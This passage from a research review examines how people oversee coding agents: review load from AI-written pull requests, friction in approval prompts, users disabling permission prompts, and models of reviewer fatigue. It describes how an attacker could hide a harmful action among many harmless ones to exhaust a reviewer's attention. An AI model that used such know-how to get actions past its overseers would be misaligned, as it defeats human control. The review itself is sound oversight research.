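These findings are the memories and opinions of the 9% of invited developers who responded. The interviewees, whom the researchers chose because they reviewed so much, were more negative than the survey respondents on several points. They complained that pull request authors ignored their comments and repeated mistakes, while survey respondents said both happened less than before. Many reviewers in the study felt they were reviewing less thoroughly, but the researchers didn't count the errors that reviewers missed.

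*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports, from the company's own records, that the average change contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier and that each developer submitted 51% more changes per month. If both figures describe the same set of changes, each developer was submitting about three times as many lines for review. Meta attributes more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to coding agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. The newsletter *what are code reviews even for*, from DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, adds that reviewers in some large groups at Meta face thousands of pending reviews.

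Meta uses these figures to argue for automating the review of low-risk changes, and DX also has a product to sell, but the figures show the same trend that developers reported in the survey. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request among its customers grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. That is less than half the size of the 160-line change in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, so a typical pull request remains readable. The strain on reviewers may come more from the number of pull requests and the occasional enormous one.

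### What makes an agent's pull request worth reviewing?

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, of whom 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria for starting a review whoever the author was. Before reviewing an AI-authored pull request, two thirds wanted it to pass its automated tests, 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42% required evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

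The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 65% selected. About half selected a very large change not split into parts, and the same share selected missing tests for a change in behaviour. A third would put off reviewing if the contributor hadn't answered earlier comments.

The researchers also asked how willing people were to accept a change without further explanation once its tests had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

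| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop is for reorganised code, where the author's claim that nothing has changed is hard to verify from tests alone. Respondents wanted an explanation of security code from almost anyone. The differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and its wording was slightly different: it asked about additional human explanation.

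*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a companion article from the same survey, reports that 44% of respondents said they would block an AI-authored pull request they still had doubts about, compared with 19% for a human-authored one. More than half said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve AI-written code, nearly double the share who said so for human-written code.

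People may not be as strict as they say. In an experiment cited in the companion article, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. Telling them that an AI had written it made no detectable difference to their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. Each developer judged an isolated revision and had no project to maintain afterwards, so the result doesn't refute the survey. But it is a reason to treat the survey as evidence of what reviewers want, not of how many errors they catch.

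Most of their conditions put the extra work on whoever submits the change. This could reduce the reviewer's work, though an agent can also produce a tidy description and passing tests. Some respondents therefore asked for evidence suited to each risk. One would require AI-generated database changes to come with the database's plan for running the command, the size of the table and a note on how to reverse the change. For the faulty deletion, the note would help the company restore its active customers' records afterwards, but it wouldn't reveal the wrong sign before the merge.

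## Does making acceptance harder lead people to catch more errors?

Extra work before acceptance can prevent errors, but how much it helps depends heavily on the kind of work. The largest trials took place in hospitals, where software required clinicians to take an extra step before placing an order. These trials did not involve AI, and the clinicians were checking their own orders. Smaller experiments have tested software dialogs and AI advice.

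### One click or a re-entered identity

A clinician who moves between several patients' records can easily order a drug for the wrong person. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) tested two ways of preventing this in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age on opening the order screen and clicked once to confirm them; another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before reaching the order screen; and a third had no extra step.

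Compared with no extra step, the click lowered the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and re-entering the identity lowered them by about 40%. These errors are so rare that odds and shares are nearly the same. The ranges of uncertainty are 2% to 28% for the click and 29% to 50% for re-entry, so the difference between the two is unlikely to be chance. This directly compares two levels of acceptance effort for the same decision.

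The researchers counted an error when a clinician cancelled an order within ten minutes and then placed it for a different patient within the next ten. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. The method misses mistakes that nobody noticed, so the trial shows only that re-entry prevented errors of the kind clinicians soon discover. It probably also prevented some that they don't.

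*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that re-entry took about 6.6 seconds. It also reports a 35% drop in errors from a similar step at another hospital. Because errors are rare, the time spent per error prevented is much longer. Columbia University gives a rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. If re-entry prevents 41% of them, clinicians would avoid one error in about 4,200 orders, which would take nearly eight hours of re-entry if every order needed its own. The actual time is lower because clinicians often place several orders in one session.

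The same kind of check takes less time per error avoided where errors are more common. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of five emergency departments in New York where doctors had to wait at least 2.5 seconds and confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. The check took about two minutes of each doctor's shift, or 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each error avoided. That seems reasonable when the error could be a dangerous drug given to the wrong person.

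### Alerts that demand a response

In one trial, requiring clinicians to respond to a drug alert made no measurable difference to how often they dropped the order. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied 1,963 clinicians who might prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common type of painkiller, a combination that can cause bleeding. Half got the hospital software's standard alert, which needed no response, and half got a customised alert that they had to answer. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the standard alerts and 25% of the customised ones. The margin of error is wide, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

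A much stronger obstacle did change what clinicians prescribed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial with 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, involving warfarin and an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely. When a clinician in one group tried to order either drug for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order and showed an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". To get past it, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or record that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. The other group saw no such alert, but pharmacists phoned them about the risk, as they had before the trial.

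Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have triggered one. Strom and Schinnar write that the block made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The share who reordered was 43% with the block and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

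The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because the block had also kept needed drugs from patients. One patient got warfarin a day late, another got it three days late, and a third got the antibiotic three days late. A fourth, who was critically ill and should have had the antibiotic as a precaution, did not get it. The blocks involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a needed drug delayed or withheld. The researchers found no infections or blood clots caused by the delays. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

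The main outcome could not reveal this problem because it counted every dropped order as a success, even those the patient needed. In the terms used for AI suggestions, the researchers measured the catch rate but not the false rejection rate. The four patients' cases suggest that the block raised both.

### Handling the key text

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) measured both rates. They paid people to review online games, and the third game's website showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install software. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and as "Miicr0s0ft", a planted sign of danger, for others. Participants didn't know the study was about security. Each saw one version of the dialog, and roughly 90 people saw each combination of design and publisher. The last column gives sensitivity ($d'$), calculated from the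 published counts.

| What the dialog did | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real publisher | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 39% | 37% | 0.1 |
| Asked people to look at the publisher, with an OK to click | 45% | 32% | 0.4 |
| Showed the publisher in yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 0.6 |
| Made people move the mouse across the publisher's name | 64% | 44% | 0.5 |
| Moved a highlight to the name during a five-second wait | 69% | 40% | 0.7 |
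| Made people retype the publisher's name | 68% | 40% | 0.7 |

With the ordinary dialog, people were about as likely to refuse Microsoft as to refuse the impostor, so they were hardly using the publisher's name. The extra click helped little. The yellow text required no extra work and did nearly as well as the most demanding designs, which surprised the researchers.

Retyping the publisher's name did make people read it. Among those who installed the fake software, 23 of 31 who had retyped the name could later pick out the misspelled publisher from a list, compared with 9 of 53 who had seen the ordinary dialog. But reading the name had not stopped them from installing the software. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling and went ahead often explained that their antivirus software would protect them.

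A second experiment, which used a request for permission to access files, showed that effort can put people off accepting harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. After a five-second wait, 27% of people granted a dangerous request and 36% a harmless one. After ten seconds, 19% and 24% did, so the longer wait discouraged both about equally. Among those who had to retype the permission, 26 of 28 refused the dangerous request, but 23 of 30 also refused the harmless one. The exact rates are uncertain with groups this small, but a design that led people to refuse three quarters of harmless requests would soon be dropped from a coding tool.

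### Does the benefit survive repetition?

In the third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same dialog repeatedly for two and a half minutes, then changed its text to tell them to press "No" if they wanted to finish early. Only 14% of people immediately noticed the change in an ordinary dialog. The yellow text now made almost no difference, with 15% noticing. The share rose to 58% when people had to move the mouse across the text, 59% when a highlight moved to it during a wait, and 73% when they had to retype it.

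The test may make the slower designs look more effective than they are. The "No" button didn't work until the text changed, and people irritated by the typing had more reason to try the button as soon as it worked.

In *Harder to Ignore*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and compared people who had seen the dialog a few times with people who had seen it many times. Repetition weakened some of the designs that delayed people, but not the two that forced them to interact with the changing text. However, these sessions lasted only minutes, whereas the effect of the Philadelphia drug block took months to fade.

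Whether extra effort helps people catch an error depends partly on what they have to do. Typing "customers" before the faulty deletion runs wouldn't reveal the wrong sign. Suppose instead that the company has 50,000 customers and expects to delete about 4,000, and the reviewer has to type the number of records the command would delete. The reviewer would find it hard to type 46,000 without noticing that something was wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this version with a coding agent.

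### Thinking before accepting AI advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people do some thinking of their own before they can accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment where 199 people made nutrition decisions with help from an AI. One design had people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and a third made them wait for it.

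These designs reduced overreliance, or accepting wrong AI advice, compared with simply showing people an explanation of the advice. The comparison grouped the designs together, so it doesn't show how much forming an answer helped and how much waiting did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people with a high *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys or seeks out mental effort. People with a low need for cognition, who may be most likely to accept bad advice, gained less.

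Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans. Their 214 participants in the UK and the US each did five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or drawing conclusions from product reviews. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed whatever extra step their group had, then rated the work again and wrote down any problems.

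| Group | People | What they had to do before the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed, from a list or in their own words |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

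There were no right or wrong answers to the prompts. People in the assumptions group missed planted errors least often, and people in the what-if group missed them most often. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance the most, but the only statistically significant difference was between the assumptions and what-if groups. The assumptions group did not do significantly better than people who just clicked "Proceed". So the experiment is better evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking a question helps.

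Even that result is uncertain. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had 55% lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no prompt. The model reverses other results too. In the raw data, people were less accurate on tasks with planted errors, but in the model they were more accurate. One possible explanation is that the model predicted mistakes, not correct answers as the article says. If so, the assumptions prompt helped considerably rather than doing harm.

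Interviews with 12 other people suggest why the assumptions prompt might have helped, if it did. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin checking it. The prompt led this person back to a particular step, where the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that the task didn't provide. Participants described the what-if prompt as hard work or an interruption more often than they did the assumptions prompt, and some used it to double-check the plan's logic instead of imagining how things might go differently. The assumptions group also received specific ideas about what to question, because an AI model had written possible assumptions for each step of the plan, while the what-if group got a general template.

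People rated the two prompts together as most helpful, and the ratings for the single prompts did not differ significantly, although according to the article's summary users found the what-if prompt more helpful. Of the 12 interviewees, six preferred the assumptions prompt, four the what-if prompt and one no prompt. Combining the prompts didn't measurably improve people's ability to find errors. They may have rated the combination highly because answering more questions feels more thorough.

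### Does the effort itself help?

The trials so far are consistent with the idea that an extra step helps when people can't complete it without taking in the information that would reveal the error. A clinician has to know which patient it is to re-enter the patient's initials, but can click a button or sit through a delay without knowing. These trials can't confirm this explanation on their own, because the demanding steps also took longer and some of them supplied new information.

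If information is what matters, supplying it without extra work should also help. Some hospitals display a photograph of the patient at the top of the record, which takes none of the clinician's time. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that clinicians at a children's hospital system had 40% lower odds of an apparent wrong-patient order when the record had a photograph, about the same reduction as from re-entry. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* also reports significantly fewer errors with photographs, among about 2.6 million orders. Neither study assigned photographs at random, and patients who have one may differ from those who don't, for instance because they are well enough to pose.

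Extra effort should do little to help people catch errors if it gives them no information, and evidence on a common hospital restriction supports this. Safety guidance used to recommend letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, so they had to close one before opening another. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* reports that a randomised trial and several weaker studies found that this did not reduce wrong-patient errors. Clinicians described risky ways around the limit, such as using a colleague's log-in, and the guidance no longer recommends the limit.

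*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a similar result from two studies of AI advice, with 264 and 210 people. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial one that left people to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on the AI compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

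Delay is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In the first dialog experiment, a five-second wait with a moving highlight did as well as retyping, and it held up fairly well under heavy repetition in the third. The highlight showed people where to look, and the wait gave them time to look there. None of these experiments compares a wait alone with the same time spent on relevant information. A hospital could test this by having one group look at a locked screen showing the patient's name for seven seconds while another group spends the same time entering the patient's details. If both groups made equally few mistakes, the typing would be unnecessary.

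Until someone runs such a test, the distinction between relevant effort and mere delay is a well-supported guess. The evidence against clicks that require no further input is stronger. Adelman and colleagues' single click reduced errors less than half as much as re-entry did, even though the patient's name was displayed, and the extra "OK" and the compulsory drug response had little or no effect.

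### Avoiding the friction

A more demanding prompt can't help people who have turned prompts off, and many people already avoid prompts that take a single choice to answer. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

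Many of the rules are broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If the company's agent put the faulty deletion inside a Python script, users with such a rule wouldn't be asked to approve it.

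Avoiding prompts isn't always careless. Someone may turn them off in a disposable environment where nothing valuable can be lost, or write a narrow rule for running tests so that the remaining prompts get more attention. The 62% also includes anyone who has used one of these options even once, and the figures don't show what users would do if prompts became more demanding. But in the experiment with a simulated assistant, people who set standing rules also ended up with the least protection. More work per prompt is unlikely to make users less inclined to avoid prompts.

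Clinicians in the hospital trials couldn't switch the extra step off, which is one reason to expect smaller benefits in a coding tool. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, thinks that professionals in fields like healthcare may tolerate such demands, but that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that impose them.

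Avoidance can cancel out the benefit of a better prompt. Suppose that 25% of sessions run without prompts and that people catch 40% of bad actions in the rest. If bad actions are equally common in both kinds of session, people stop 30% of them overall. A new prompt makes users type out what a command will affect, and the catch rate rises to 60%. If half of all sessions now run without prompts because users find the typing tiresome, people still stop 30% of bad actions. Researchers who looked only at the prompts people answered would find that the catch rate had risen by half.

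## Is it better to ask people less often, or at a different point?

If a tool interrupts people so often that they turn its prompts off, asking less often might protect them better than making each prompt harder to accept. The tool could ask only about risky actions, or ask at a different time, such as before the work begins or partway through a task.

The case for asking less often is that people have limited attention and every unnecessary prompt uses some of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of file damage, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users did this because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. We can't tell from the reports whether these users would have kept the prompts on if there had been fewer.

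People who keep answering may also pay less attention over time. Yu and colleagues found that as reviewers gained experience with agents' pull requests, the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could also explain the drop.

One way to cut prompts is to run the agent in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and websites it can reach, and have the tool automatically approve actions inside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reports that this removed 84% of Claude Code's prompts. But it is only safe if someone has set the limits correctly. The faulty deletion does no damage if the company's agent can't reach the live customer database, but if the sandbox allows access, the deletion can run without anybody seeing it.

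Software can also rate the risk of each action and ask a person only about the risky ones. The review concluded in May 2026 that this was the only approach claimed to combine few prompts with strong security, and that no commercial product used it. Claude Code's auto mode is similar, except that an AI model reviews the actions in the user's place.

### A model in which attention runs out

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when a person receives more requests than they can read carefully. An automated filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to the person, so lowering the threshold sends them more requests.

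Turan assumes that the person catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches their capacity, $C$. After that, each further request makes them 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. At request number $n$, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

$$r(n) = \max(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; n - C))$$

A person with a capacity of 25 catches every problem up to the 25th request, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. They never recover, because the model includes no breaks.

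A dangerous action can get through because the filter didn't flag it for review or because a tired person approved it. If the filter flags very few actions, many dangerous ones get through, so lowering its threshold improves protection at first. But if the filter works reasonably well, more and more of the actions it adds as the threshold falls are harmless. Reviewing them still tires the person, who then misses more of the dangerous ones. Beyond some point, lowering the threshold further lets more dangerous actions through than it stops.

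In an example with invented numbers, an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them bad, and the reviewer has capacity for 25. The bad actions are evenly spaced among the requests.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Bad actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Bad actions caught | Bad actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest 20 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| The riskiest 50 | 9 | 87% | 7.8 | 2.2 |
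| The riskiest 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| All 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

Sending the reviewer 50 of the 200 actions works best here, although one bad action then goes ahead unreviewed. If the reviewer gets all 200, they approve about six of the ten bad actions.

Asking less often helps only if the filter mostly leaves out harmless actions, because even a tired reviewer catches some bad actions in this model. If the filter picked 50 actions at random, only two or three of them would be bad, and the reviewer would catch about 2.2 on average, fewer than the 3.8 they would catch by reviewing everything.

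Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, using rules and an AI model to score their risk.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data. The fall in protection follows from that assumption, so the simulation isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a human study to measure the curve.

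Turan also deliberately chose many hard cases and counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. Of these, 52 only needed someone's approval, which a careful person might well have given. In ordinary work, where bad actions are much rarer, the best share to send for human review could be far below 64%.

People may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. If real users differ this much, a single threshold would result in too many approval requests for some and too few for others.

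An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, Turan tried a filter that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer approved the harmful one 40% of the time. With a filter that sent only 26%, the attack didn't begin to work until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

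### Does asking less help real reviewers?

In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, the model filter cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and users' own rules cut them to an average of 10.9, but neither raised the catch rate. This is consistent with Turan's model, which predicts almost no benefit in such a short session. With a capacity of 25, nobody would tire within 18 prompts. Even with a capacity of 10, the average catch rate over 18 prompts would be 96% instead of 100%, and groups of about 40 people are too small to detect that difference.

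In Anthropic's longer sessions with paid testers, the catch rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% later. This fits the idea that attention runs out, although fatigue may not be the cause. Turan's reviewer, however, starts with a catch rate of 100%.

Suppose the reviewer in the invented example caught 17% of bad actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. They would catch about 1.5 of the ten bad actions if they saw only the riskiest 50 requests, and 0.8 if they saw all 200. Asking less often would still be better, but more than eight bad actions would get through either way, because fewer prompts can't do much for people who weren't reading carefully to begin with.

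### Checking partway through a task

Many agents carry out a whole task before anyone checks the result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when an earlier check would save time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Most looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point on.

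The researchers used this sequence to predict how long checks and repairs would take. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{check}} + P(\text{no error})\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P(\text{first error at } m)\,\big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\big]$$

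$V(j)$ is the expected time still needed after step $j$ if all later checks come at the best moments. Suppose the last check came after step $i$ and the new one comes after step $j$. If every step in between is right, the person spends time only on the new check. If step $m$ is the first wrong one, the person also inspects $m-i$ steps to find it and explains the fix, and the agent redoes steps $m$ to $j$. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best time for each check.

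Another invented example shows why the agent's reliability matters. A task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and an extra check after step 5 takes 15 seconds. If there is a mistake in the first five steps, the check saves the 100 seconds the agent would otherwise spend redoing the last five. An agent that gets 90% of steps right has a 41% chance of making such a mistake, so the check saves 41 seconds on average. If the agent gets 99% right, the chance is 5%, and the 15-second check saves only five seconds on average.

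Zhou and colleagues tested their method with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with extra checks when the formula recommended them. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 people (81%) preferred them.

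| When the agent made its mistake | Effect of extra checks on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| In the middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers compared only runs in which the agent made a mistake, but by their accuracy figures about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and an extra check in those runs only takes up time. The experiment also had no group with a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway, so it can't show that the formula's timing was better than a rough guess.

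The experiment measured time, and the researchers don't report what share of mistakes people caught. Their formula assumes that a person recognises every mistake during a check, but in the preliminary study people failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 runs. Most participants in the main experiment thought the extra checks reduced errors, but that is an opinion. Participants also spent 38% less time on each check, which could mean that shorter stretches of work are easier to judge or that people looked less carefully.

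The formula also assumes that the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the step. Rerunning a step can't restore deleted customer records, so the command has to be checked before it runs, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require checks for such high-stakes actions.

### Approving a plan before the work starts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared involving people before the work with involving them during it. The study assigned 248 participants to four groups and had them use an AI assistant for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it started, and some could approve or change each action as it carried out the plan. The assistant used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in current agents.

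| Could edit the plan | Could change each action | People | Average plan quality (out of 5) | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63 | 3.8 | 54% |
| No | Yes | 64 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Yes | No | 61 | 3.6 | 47% |
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results could be due to chance, but editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Three of the assistant's plans were flawless to begin with, and people's edits lowered the average quality of all three. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% when people couldn't edit the plan and 75% to 82% when they could.

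Editing did help with one flawed plan. The user wanted two currency exchanges, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to use this plan unchanged got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did.

People were also poor at judging which plans to trust. Those who couldn't edit the plans expressed distrust in about 13% of their answers, whether the plan was flawed or flawless. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, because one of them still led to the right result about three quarters of the time. But the currency plan never worked unedited, and only 11% to 20% of people in these groups distrusted it.

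Changing individual actions clearly helped with one task, planning a trip to Japan. After the plan was complete, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of people got a correct result when they couldn't step in at that point, compared with 22% to 23% when they could. He and colleagues conclude that involving people during the work helps more consistently than involving them in planning.

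An agent can have a good plan and still carry it out incorrectly. The assistant had a top-quality plan, with all the necessary details, in 717 cases, and it still produced the wrong result in 235 of them. In about 115 of those failures, it chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong value. Current agents probably do this much less often, but the wrong sign in the deletion command is the same kind of mistake, and it also followed a correct plan.

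Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but the edits in this experiment show that changing a plan doesn't always improve it. Prompts that make people question a plan's assumptions, like those Ghosh and colleagues tested, might help them find flaws, but can't reveal mistakes the agent hasn't made yet.

### How developers spread their checking

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 oversee agents at several points instead of relying on a single approval. Before giving an agent a task, some write standing instructions or list things it must never delete. They then work out a plan with the agent, sometimes writing the most important lines of code themselves, and divide the work into small parts that they can test separately. Agents finish small parts quickly, which may be why the developers leave most of their checking until the agent has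 finished. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company, and people who give agents longer tasks may work differently.

Planning can make later review easier. One developer said that an agent has less room for error when it writes a small function with a clearly defined input and result. But planning can also replace some of the review. Several developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Someone who reviewed the customer deletion this way would see that the plan matched the company's request but would miss the wrong sign.

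The developers also check some work much more closely than other work. One developer reads and approves every line of code that other parts of a system depend on. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design doesn't matter.

Stopping an agent partway can take more work than Zhou and colleagues' formula allows for. They assume the agent can continue from the point of the mistake once someone has corrected it. Two developers found such corrections inefficient and unreliable, and one of them usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. In the ten-step example, restarting after a mistake in step 5 would mean repeating five steps instead of one, although finding the mistake only at the end would mean repeating all ten.
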